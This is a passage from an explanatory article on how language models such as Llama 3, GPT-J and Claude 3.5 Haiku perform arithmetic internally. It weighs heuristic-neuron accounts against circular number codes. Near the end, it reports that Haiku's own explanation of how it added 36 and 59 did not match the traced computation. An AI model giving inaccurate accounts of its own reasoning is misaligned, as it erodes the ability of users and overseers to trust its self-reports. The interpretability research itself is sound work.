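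Within this MLP, 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) account for most of its contribution to addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Those in the period-10 group, for example, have activations that repeat every 10 as the sum increases, and they write to the plane that holds the period-10 circle. Each neuron adds its own vector, and the vectors in a group combine into one that points in the right direction, so no single neuron computes the angle of the sum. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons in the period-2 group, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if the small circles separate adjacent numbers.

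Llama's gated MLPs also provide the multiplication that the Clock needs, since each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. On the questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a function of one operand by a function of the other, much as the trigonometric formulas do. In plain addition, both values in every neuron depend on both operands. Their product still contains the necessary terms, but also unwanted ones that other neurons would have to cancel. The location of the step and its circular output are therefore much better established in Llama than the exact formula.

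The strongest sign that the procedure is general is that Llama reuses it for problems that are not written as sums. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 on the same circles it uses for ordinary addition, gets 14, and converts this to February in later layers. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the vector from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output the sum, here 14, and never a month. For questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as the one about twenty months after October, the copied vector still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the mistake arose after the addition, when the model converted the number to a month.

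## The view that models combine many heuristic neurons

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B form neat groups, each with its own period. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier examined a far larger set of neurons in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, and found much less order. In their account, the late MLPs contain thousands of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because it receives more of these small increases than any other number. No single neuron calculates the answer, and the neurons don't carry out steps of a shared procedure. They call this a bag of heuristics, and they regard the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found as only one part of it.

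### Selecting the neurons

Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in the middle and late layers one at a time at the last position and averaged each one's effect over many prompts. Few neurons had a large effect. The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each of the four operations and kept the top 200 in every layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 per operation across 16 layers. Faithfulness stayed high when they set all other neurons in these layers to their averages.

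An independent test confirms that a small number of neurons matter most. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, selected 320 neurons from the same layers of the same model. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while accuracy was 92.1% when 320 random neurons were set to zero.

This result doesn't favour either account of how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J could solve most additions with 1% of its neurons, and they used the Clock algorithm to explain those neurons. The two accounts differ on what the selected neurons do.

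### What a neuron detects and what it adds

Nikankin and colleagues treat an MLP as a memory made up of keys and values. A neuron's key is the set of input weights that determines which inputs activate it. Its value is the fixed vector $v^{n}$ that it adds to the residual stream when it is active. If $u_r$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the answer $r$, the neuron changes the logit of $r$ by approximately

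$$\Delta_n(r)=h_{post}^{n}\,\left(v^{n}\cdot u_r\right)$$

where $h_{post}^{n}$ is its activation. The idea comes from research on simple MLPs. A neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two readings of the input, but the researchers treat the product as a single activation.

To find out what a key detects, they plotted the neuron's activation on a grid for all pairs of operands from 0 to 300. A neuron that depends on one operand produces horizontal or vertical stripes, and one that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes. To find out what a value promotes, they applied the output matrix to $v^{n}$ and listed the number tokens with the highest scores. The table shows five of their examples.

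| Operation | Layer | The neuron responds when | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 31 | the result is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Subtraction | 30 | the operands are identical | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Multiplication | 16 | the second operand is below 100 and ends in 1 | 844, 848, 873, 985 |
| Multiplication | 30 | the result is a multiple of 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
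| Division | 24 | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

The neuron in layer 31 is a direct heuristic. Its activation depends on both operands, and its value raises the scores of results that fit the pattern. The neuron in layer 16 is an indirect heuristic, since it responds only to the second operand and its highest-scoring tokens have no obvious connection with that operand. The researchers infer that indirect heuristics provide information for later layers to use.

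They sorted the patterns into five types by looking at many such grids:

- A range heuristic responds when an operand or the result lies in a certain interval. The intervals are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide, or 2, 10 or 100 for division.
- A modulo heuristic responds when an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 13.
- A pattern heuristic responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Last digits belong here rather than under modulo.
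- An identical-operands heuristic responds when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such neurons promote 0.
- A multi-result heuristic, which the researchers defined only for division, promotes two to four unrelated results.

### Matching neurons to patterns

With 3,200 neurons per operation and hundreds of possible patterns, the researchers needed an automatic way to decide which neuron implements which heuristic. Suppose that the candidate is "the result is between 150 and 180" in addition. The procedure first lists the $k$ prompts that fit this description. It then lists the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is strongest. For an indirect heuristic, "strongest" means the highest activation. For a direct one, it means the largest contribution to the logit of the correct answer, which is the activation multiplied by the score that the neuron's value gives to that answer. The matching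 score is the share of prompts that appear on both lists:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\left|P_{\text{heuristic}}\cap P_{\text{neuron}}\right|}{k}$$

The neuron receives the label if the score is at least 0.6. The procedure compares every neuron with every heuristic, so a neuron can receive several labels. On average, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for an operation received at least one label. The remaining neurons had patterns that were hard to describe, but they also affect the answer, and the researchers think they may belong to the bag too.

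### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate the combination with three neurons that are active on "226 - 68 =". One, in layer 24, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds to results that end in 8. The third implements an indirect heuristic, responding to second operands between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, such as 68.

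This table uses a simplified count to show how such patterns can single out one number. Each candidate gets one point for every pattern it fits. The points are invented for illustration, but all five patterns are of kinds the researchers define.

| Pattern of the result | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
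| ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Many numbers fit each pattern, but of these four candidates only 158 fits all five. The model adds up thousands of contributions of different sizes, some of which may count towards wrong answers, rather than eliminating candidates one by one. It can therefore still answer correctly when one neuron fails to respond, as long as the others give 158 the highest total. Unlike a general algorithm, though, this mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

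### Switching heuristics off

If the account is right, switching off a heuristic should mainly affect the calculations that fit it. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that did not, and set all neurons labeled with that heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from an initial 95%, on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others.

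About two-thirds of the answers thus remained correct without the heuristic. The researchers say this is because some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their label, and because each prompt also activates several other heuristics that still support the right answer.

In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they used the operands and the correct result to identify the heuristics that should apply, then set the neurons that best matched those heuristics to zero. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The same held for Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and in Pythia removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Because removing the relevant neurons had the same effect early in Pythia's training, they conclude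 on their project page that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely".

Setting activations to zero can disrupt a model, but the comparison neurons received the same treatment, so disruption alone can't explain the difference. A bigger concern is how the researchers chose the neurons. A neuron gets a high matching score for a direct heuristic if it contributes most to the correct answer on prompts that fit the heuristic's pattern. The second experiment therefore removes neurons that were selected because they tend to support the answer to the prompt being tested. Accuracy would probably fall even if those neurons were parts of a larger, organised procedure. The experiment does show that their combined contributions are large enough to decide the answer, and that simple labels are a fairly good guide to which neurons support which answers.

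In a more demanding test, Du and colleagues tried to change the model's answer in a specific way. They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit. To change a final 6 to a 7, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7. These changes succeeded in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. A random disturbance would hardly ever produce the intended digit, so these neurons do carry specific information about the result.

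The exceptions are informative too. These are the success rates for sums that originally ended in 0:

| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.6% | 95.2% | 89.1% | 29.9% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 93.4% |

The change to 9 works almost as well as the change to 2, while 4, 5 and 6 are the hardest targets. On a circle of ten digits, 9 is next to 0, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the opposite side from 0. If the model had ten unrelated detectors for last digits, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the helical number code but did not investigate it.

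### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly with operands up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. The model might have too few heuristics for some calculations, or it might have enough heuristics but they might support the right answer too weakly.

They compared 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 incorrectly answered ones. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts the model got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. They conclude that the heuristics exist but sometimes promote the right answer too weakly, either because a neuron fails to respond or because its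 value gives that answer a low score.

This is modest support for the theory. A model answers incorrectly when some other token scores higher than the right one, so almost any account of the late MLPs would predict weaker support for the right answer in those cases. The difference was also small. A stronger test would use the heuristics to predict which calculations the model gets wrong, or which wrong number it gives.

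Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the first kind on a different task in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to the same unit, or it could use two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues conflict in this example, and the models' errors were concentrated in cases where the cues roughly cancelled out.

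The researchers then tried to predict how strongly the smallest Qwen3 model preferred one metric length over the other. The directions of the two cues explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, compared with 69% for the true difference in length on a logarithmic scale. For pairs of nearly equal length, the figures were 76% and 2%, although the true difference varies little among such pairs, so it was unlikely to explain much. These results make it more plausible that language models generally handle numbers with a bag of heuristics, but they don't show that Llama 3 subtracts this way.

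### How far the operations share neurons

A general procedure for arithmetic might use the same neurons for several operations, while a collection of separate rules might not. Nikankin and colleagues compared the 3,200-neuron sets for each pair of operations and found an average overlap of 54%, which they describe as relatively low. They therefore analyse a separate neuron-level circuit for each operation.

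The figure is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of neurons in the two sets combined. For two sets of 3,200, a 54% overlap means they share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. Two random sets of the same size would share only about 1.5% of their neurons. The claim that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it also seems to refer to the combined set, because an operation that shares 70% of its neurons with another can have at most 30% that are unique to it.

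The four operations thus rely on many of the same neurons. However, a neuron can respond to different patterns in different operations, such as addition and subtraction, so Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons separately for each operation.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

All these experiments used bare calculations such as "226 - 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons when the calculation appears in a word problem or a line of Python code. They studied Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B.

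Accuracy depends heavily on how a problem is written. Of 2,520 multiplications whose result fits in one token, Llama 3 8B solved 75% when they were written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems. The 1B model solved 21%, 73% and 48%. A model could fail in one format because it uses different neurons there, or because the same neurons receive poorer information.

For each combination of format and operation, the researchers used 100 correctly answered prompts to find the important neurons and another 100 for most of the tests. They estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and kept 2,000 candidates per layer, then measured the candidates' effects by activation patching and ranked them again. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more, so the most important neurons are the most likely to serve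 all three formats.

These shared neurons are also important to the answer. The researchers selected the neurons that ranked in the top 100 to 500 of their layer in all three formats, then set the other late neurons to their averages. The models kept nearly all of their normal performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed larger sets of neurons. Setting only the shared neurons to their averages quickly degraded performance, while doing the same to equally many random neurons had little effect.

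Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. It corrected 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications and about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results for divisions were less consistent when the activations came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

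The researchers conclude that failures mostly arise from different activations in the same neurons. The copying experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the late neurons in the successful run already carry the correct result, and copying their activations copies that result too. The experiment shows that the model passes the answer to the output in much the same way in all three formats, but the model may still calculate the answer differently in each.

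To address this last question, the study labels the shared neurons separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' procedure. It groups the labels into families such as "range of the result" or "digit pattern of an operand". The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats, where 1 means the families are identical.

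| Operation | Same families in all three formats | Expected by chance | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of neurons belong to exactly the same families in all three formats. This is far above chance, and most neurons keep at least some of their families. The strict measure probably understates how stable the neurons are, because a small change in a matching score can add or remove a label. Agreement is weaker in the smaller models. For addition, it falls from 53.9% in the 8B model to 44.3% in the 3B model and 36.0% in the 1B model.

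Mamidanna and colleagues found that the few attention connections sufficient for bare sums are not enough for word problems. This is compatible with Naganna and colleagues' results, because the Naganna experiments left attention intact. A model may need extra steps to find the numbers and the operation in a story, and then use largely the same late neurons as for a bare sum.

### How much the labels explain

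The 91% figure is the main evidence that heuristics account for most of the important neurons. It depends on how the researchers defined the categories, their decision to let a neuron fit several, and the threshold they set for a match.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use different categories from the ones people define. When Du and colleagues applied the 0.6 threshold to their own 320 neurons, only 66 of them, or about 20%, matched at least one heuristic. They had used a narrower set of categories, each consisting of one digit in one place of the result, and they describe a procedure that ranks prompts by activation alone. The share of neurons a researcher can label therefore depends heavily on which labels are available, and the two figures don't contradict each other. Du and colleagues' classifier could still predict the digits from the 320 activations with over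 90% accuracy, so much of the information about digits must be spread over neurons that match no single-digit label.

The threshold is also easier to reach by chance when a pattern is common. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose 0.6 by estimating the number of false matches by hand. Results between 150 and 180 make up about 6% of additions with operands up to 300, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.06, and a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a real match. But half of all additions have an even result, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 for that pattern. In multiplication, roughly three-quarters of the results are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would usually pass.

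One of Nikankin and colleagues' own examples may be a case of this. A multiplication neuron in layer 21 is labeled "result between 150 and 180" and "even result". The first label looks right because most of the neuron's ten highest-scoring tokens are close to that range, but the second looks accidental because four of them (171, 169, 17 and 785) are odd. Common patterns may also help explain why Naganna and colleagues could label all the shared multiplication neurons in Llama 3 8B but only 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons.

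A neuron can have several labels, which makes it harder to say what any one heuristic contributes. Naganna and colleagues list about 2,300 labels for the shared addition neurons in the symbolic format, roughly three or four per neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to results near 255 may count as a detector for the range 240 to 270, for the range 250 to 300 and for a 5 in the tens place. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic also removes parts of several others, so the average loss of 29 points is not the effect of one heuristic alone.

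Overlapping labels may also reflect a simpler organisation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B. The model's heuristic neurons usually belonged to the circuit for the digit their heuristic depends on. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The researchers' preliminary interpretation is that the heuristic neurons are parts of a procedure that handles each digit separately.

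The labels also don't show how a neuron detects its pattern. About four in five of the labels for shared addition neurons describe the result, such as its range or last digit. A neuron can only respond to a property of the result if its inputs contain suitable information about both operands. Their approximate sizes may be enough for a range, but to get the last digit of 226 − 68, the model has to combine a 6 and an 8 to get another 8, which is itself a small subtraction. Indirect heuristics could provide the last digit of each operand, but some part of the network still has to subtract them.

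## The view that both accounts describe one mechanism

A network that represents the last digits of 226 and 68 as angles on a circle could find the last digit of 226 − 68 by subtracting one angle from the other. This suggests a third view of the late MLPs, in which heuristic neurons and Fourier features are parts of one mechanism. In this view, the residual stream carries the operands and the result in a circular code, and the neurons read from and write to that code. This would explain why researchers find rules such as "the result ends in 8" when they study single neurons, but find circles when they study the vector that all the neurons share.

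Work from both camps offers some support for this view. Nikankin and colleagues mention "heuristics relying on these features" in discussing Fourier features, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that linear and periodic functions describe the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons fairly well. But the two accounts are more compatible for some heuristics than for others.

### How a wave becomes a rule

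Suppose that the residual stream holds a sum $s$ as a position on the circle of period 10. With suitable weights, the input to a neuron in a simple MLP is a wave that peaks whenever $s$ ends in 5:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}$$

As an illustration, let the neuron subtract 0.85 from this value and output what is left, or zero if the result is negative:

| Last digit of the sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
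|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input rises and falls smoothly, but the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. These are the sums that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, so the neuron implements a modulo heuristic, although Nikankin and colleagues group last-digit rules with digit patterns. A wave of period 2 can pick out even results, and one of period 5 can pick out multiples of 5. If the wave follows the first operand instead of the sum, the neuron shows the stripes of an indirect heuristic.

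The cut-off of 0.85 is invented, but Kantamneni and Tegmark in effect tested the same idea in GPT-J. They replaced neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves, left each neuron's non-linear function and output vector unchanged, and found that the model still worked fairly well. For two-digit addition, applying a cut-off to waves can therefore account for most of what these neurons do.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also took the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits and checked which answers each one promotes. If a neuron mainly reads a wave of the sum with a certain period, it often raises and lowers the answers' scores with that same period. Such a neuron is a direct heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, since it detects a property of the result and promotes the numbers that have it. But the match is loose, because simple trigonometric functions don't describe the promoted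 answers well.

The labelling procedure makes it even harder to tell a wave from a rule. Suppose the cut-off in the illustration were 0 instead of 0.85. The neuron would then respond to sums ending in any digit from 3 to 7, and most strongly to those ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure uses only the $k$ prompts on which a neuron responds most strongly. If $k$ is the number of sums that end in 5, and the neuron's output vector also favours such answers, the neuron perfectly matches the rule "ends in 5" under this procedure. The smooth neuron and the strict one therefore receive the same label, so the high share of labelled neurons in Llama 3 8B is not evidence against waves. Later studies that use the same procedure and threshold, such as the one by Naganna and colleagues, can't separate the two possibilities either.

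### Heuristics that the circles cannot explain

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, like the one in layer 24 that helps to answer "226 - 68 =", is harder to build because a wave of period 100 repeats outside that range. If the wave is centred on 165, its cosine is 0.59 at 150 and 180, and 0.54 at 149 and 181, so a cut-off of 0.55 includes 150 to 180 and excludes the results on either side. But the wave also peaks at 65 and 265, so the neuron would fire for results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280 as well.

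Adding shorter waves doesn't help. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 all divide 100, so anything a neuron computes from these circles repeats every 100. The neuron needs some other information about size.

The linear part of the helix can help distinguish results that differ by 100. When GPT-J adds two numbers below 100, the answer is at most 198, so a slight upward slope is enough to put 165 above 65. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300, so a subtraction can also give 265. The same slope puts 265 higher still, so a single cut-off can't select only the middle peak, at 165. A gated neuron could select it by multiplying two values computed from its input. For example, the product of $s-130$ and $200-s$ is positive only when the result $s$ is between 130 and 200.

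A longer wave would also work. If the neuron adds a wave of period 200 centred on 165 to the wave of period 100, the total is 2 at 165 but 0 at 65 and 265. Among results up to 300, a cut-off of 1.45 then selects only those from 150 to 180.

Some models do have long waves. Zhou and colleagues found that the MLPs of their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL relied on them for the approximate size of an answer. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark were surprised to find that many neurons promote answers with a period of about 200, and they suggest that this separates answers below 100 from those above it. However, they analysed only answers from 0 to 198. A wave of period 200 is about the longest that fits in this range, so a simple preference for larger or smaller answers could look much the same.

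The labels are more informative for ranges than for last digits. Suppose a neuron reads and writes only the circle of period 100. For subtractions with operands up to 300, the prompts that activate it most strongly would be spread over results near 65, 165 and 265. Its matching score for "between 150 and 180" would be about 0.33, far below the threshold of 0.6. Neurons that receive this label must therefore get information about size from another source, such as the line or a longer wave.

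A few heuristics are even harder to explain with circles. One multiplication neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to multiples of 13. A circle whose period divides 100 puts 13 and 113 at the same point, though 113 is not a multiple of 13. Information about size wouldn't help much, since multiples of 13 occur throughout the range. Feucht and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for waves of every period from 1 to 150 during addition, and could reliably recover only periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100. The model may represent numbers differently for multiplication, or it may have memorised some multiples of 13.

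### Neurons that fit both descriptions

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are the clearest case of neurons that fit both descriptions. The researchers took the few directions that carry the result after this layer and measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies along them. Few neurons scored highly, and a cut-off chosen by eye left 28 for plain addition. The same procedure gave 26 neurons for questions about hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of these neurons are among the 28.

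The researchers then changed the activations of either these neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table shows accuracy for sums of numbers up to 100 and for time questions that span at most one full cycle, such as twelve months.

| Task | Unchanged | Others set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
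| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution on all four tasks. But the other layers stayed intact throughout, and the model still solved about a quarter of the additions with the 28 neurons set to zero, compared with about 0.5% expected from guessing. Some of the calculation must therefore happen outside these neurons.

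Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing them. Feucht and colleagues think this is because the activations swing between positive and negative as the sum increases, so a neuron pushes the result towards one side of its circle for some sums and towards the opposite side for others. Reversing the sign sends the result the wrong way, whereas removing the neuron only weakens it. Describing such a neuron as a heuristic that either applies or doesn't would miss half of what it contributes.

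### How one layer adds on several circles

A neuron in Llama's gated MLP has two sets of input weights, called the gate vector and the up vector, and multiplies the two values they produce. In questions about time, many of the 28 neurons use one vector to read the starting time and the other to read the number of hours, days or months to add.

One neuron in the period-5 group fits both accounts. For questions about hours, its gate value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up value is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product of the two values is therefore large for "six hours after 15:00", where the sum is 21. Nikankin and colleagues' terms describe this neuron well, as a combination of two modulo heuristics, one for each operand, but it also belongs to a group that computes a position on a circle.

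The trigonometry explains why the group needs several neurons. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers on one circle, then

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\cos(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

$$-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(\alpha+\beta)-\cos(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

Each product contains a wave of the sum and an unneeded wave of the difference. Adding the two products cancels the difference waves and leaves $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$. This is idealised because the real neurons' gate values first pass through a function that almost removes negative values. No pair of neurons is likely to follow the formulas exactly, but the contributions of the six neurons in the period-5 group still add up to roughly the right position.

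In plain addition, the gate and up vectors each respond to both operands, perhaps because the operands are already partly mixed when they reach the MLP. Feucht and colleagues could swap one operand without disturbing the other in only 62 to 64% of plain additions, far less often than in questions about hours, weekdays and months.

Of the two neurons in the period-2 group, one fires when one number is even and the other odd, which makes the sum odd, and the other fires only when both numbers are even. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the result in opposite directions. These neurons are equally easy to describe as heuristics about odd and even operands or as the two points of a very small circle. Neither neuron seems to cover the case of two odd numbers. Other neurons may mark such sums as even, or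 the lack of a push towards odd may be enough.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article on the same study by Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of neural networks, describes the layer as solving several small additions in parallel, one for each circle. These additions are independent, so the layer never has to carry a digit from one place to the next. At this level, the layer follows a general procedure, but it does each small addition with a handful of neurons that respond to particular combinations of remainders.

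### What the month questions add

The reuse of this layer for hours, weekdays and months is further evidence for a shared code. Llama has a circle of weekdays and a circle of months, which probes can find at the positions of those words. But at the last position, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find these circles for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 has produced the sum.

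The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds in base ten first. For intervals of up to two years, it answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, as in "three months after June". When the sum was above 12 and the answer wrapped past December, accuracy was 55%. Wrapping around would take no extra step if the model added on a circle of twelve months.

When the researchers copied the sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of 114 increased along with that of 14, and 114 sometimes became more likely than 14. The copied sum lacked information about hundreds, which the researchers suggest the model doesn't need to represent in questions about months. A code made only of circles with periods up to 100 should produce this ambiguity. The result also agrees with the finding that the two period-100 neurons matter only for plain addition.

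To test the circles directly, the researchers trained linear probes on plain addition alone to read the cosine and sine of the sum for each period. They then changed the vector in month questions so that the probes would read a different sum. For example, "four months after March" normally gives 7, or July. If they changed the vector so that the probes would read 6, the model was expected to answer June. On average, such changes worked.

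However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size for the intervention to work, and even then it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". Later layers must therefore also use other information, or weigh it against what the circles carry. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete too. When the researchers kept only these neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers. This suggests that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods, which range heuristics would need. The researchers also say they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays. In one experiment, the results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while in another they were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0. The researchers studied only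 one model, and they warn against assuming that others work the same way.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They used a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component that imitates them. This component consists of many units called features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern. The researchers can then trace which features activate which others on a given prompt.

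They found two paths from the numbers in 36 + 59 to the answer. One path tracks approximate size. Features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path tracks the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number that ends in 9, then one for adding a 6 and a 9, and then one for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

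The individual features look like heuristics. They respond to ranges and last digits, and the size estimates are quite rough, with 57 used for 59 and 92 for 95. But they are also organised, since one chain finds the last digit exactly and another finds the approximate size. Zhou and colleagues found the same division in GPT-2-XL. The analysis of Haiku thus supports the idea that heuristics can be steps in an orderly procedure, although it didn't test whether Haiku represents numbers on circles.

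The researchers call the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 a lookup table feature, as if the model looked up the answer in a memorised table. A circular code could supply such a feature. As another illustration, take a neuron whose input is the sum of two waves, one for each operand:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10}$$

This is 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits. A cut-off of 1.85 therefore picks out that one pair, so two circles can produce one entry of the table. Haiku's feature also responds when $a$ ends in 9 and $b$ ends in 6, so it would have to combine two such conditions.

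A table like this is much smaller than a table of sums. Ignoring order, there are only 55 pairs of digits, so 55 entries are enough to find the last digit of the sum of any two numbers. Column addition also relies on a memorised table of this kind, since pupils learn that 6 + 9 is 15 before they learn to add longer numbers. A general algorithm can therefore use a lookup table at one step.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it responds where the end time should be minute 45, because the period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It also responds in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, and the model can predict this year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s,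 the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Haiku, like Llama, thus uses the same components for additions that appear in very different contexts.

Haiku's explanation of its answer did not match this analysis. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It probably learned this explanation from descriptions of the school method in its training data.

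The method is limited because it traces an approximate imitation of the MLPs rather than the MLPs themselves. The imitation also describes the calculation as separate features, each with its own pattern. A continuous circle could therefore show up as a set of neighbouring patches, such as "ends in 8" and "ends in 9", much as a cut-off turns a wave into a rule. The division into features therefore doesn't show that the model itself stores separate rules.

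### What the two sides still dispute

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models have Fourier features but call them "only a partial view", because many other features and heuristics also contribute to the answers. They wrote this about Zhou and colleagues' study, before Kantamneni and Tegmark published theirs. The objection is still reasonable for operations other than addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix was less effective than the leading PCA directions for division and for multiplication by 1.5, and Feucht and colleagues studied only addition and questions that require it. Most of the detailed evidence on multiplication and division still comes from labeled neurons.

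Kantamneni and Tegmark see a definite algorithm in which each group of components has a role, but they allow that a model may use other methods at the same time. They also think Llama 3.1 8B probably uses a modified algorithm, partly because its neurons look different from GPT-J's, a difference they suspect is related to gating.

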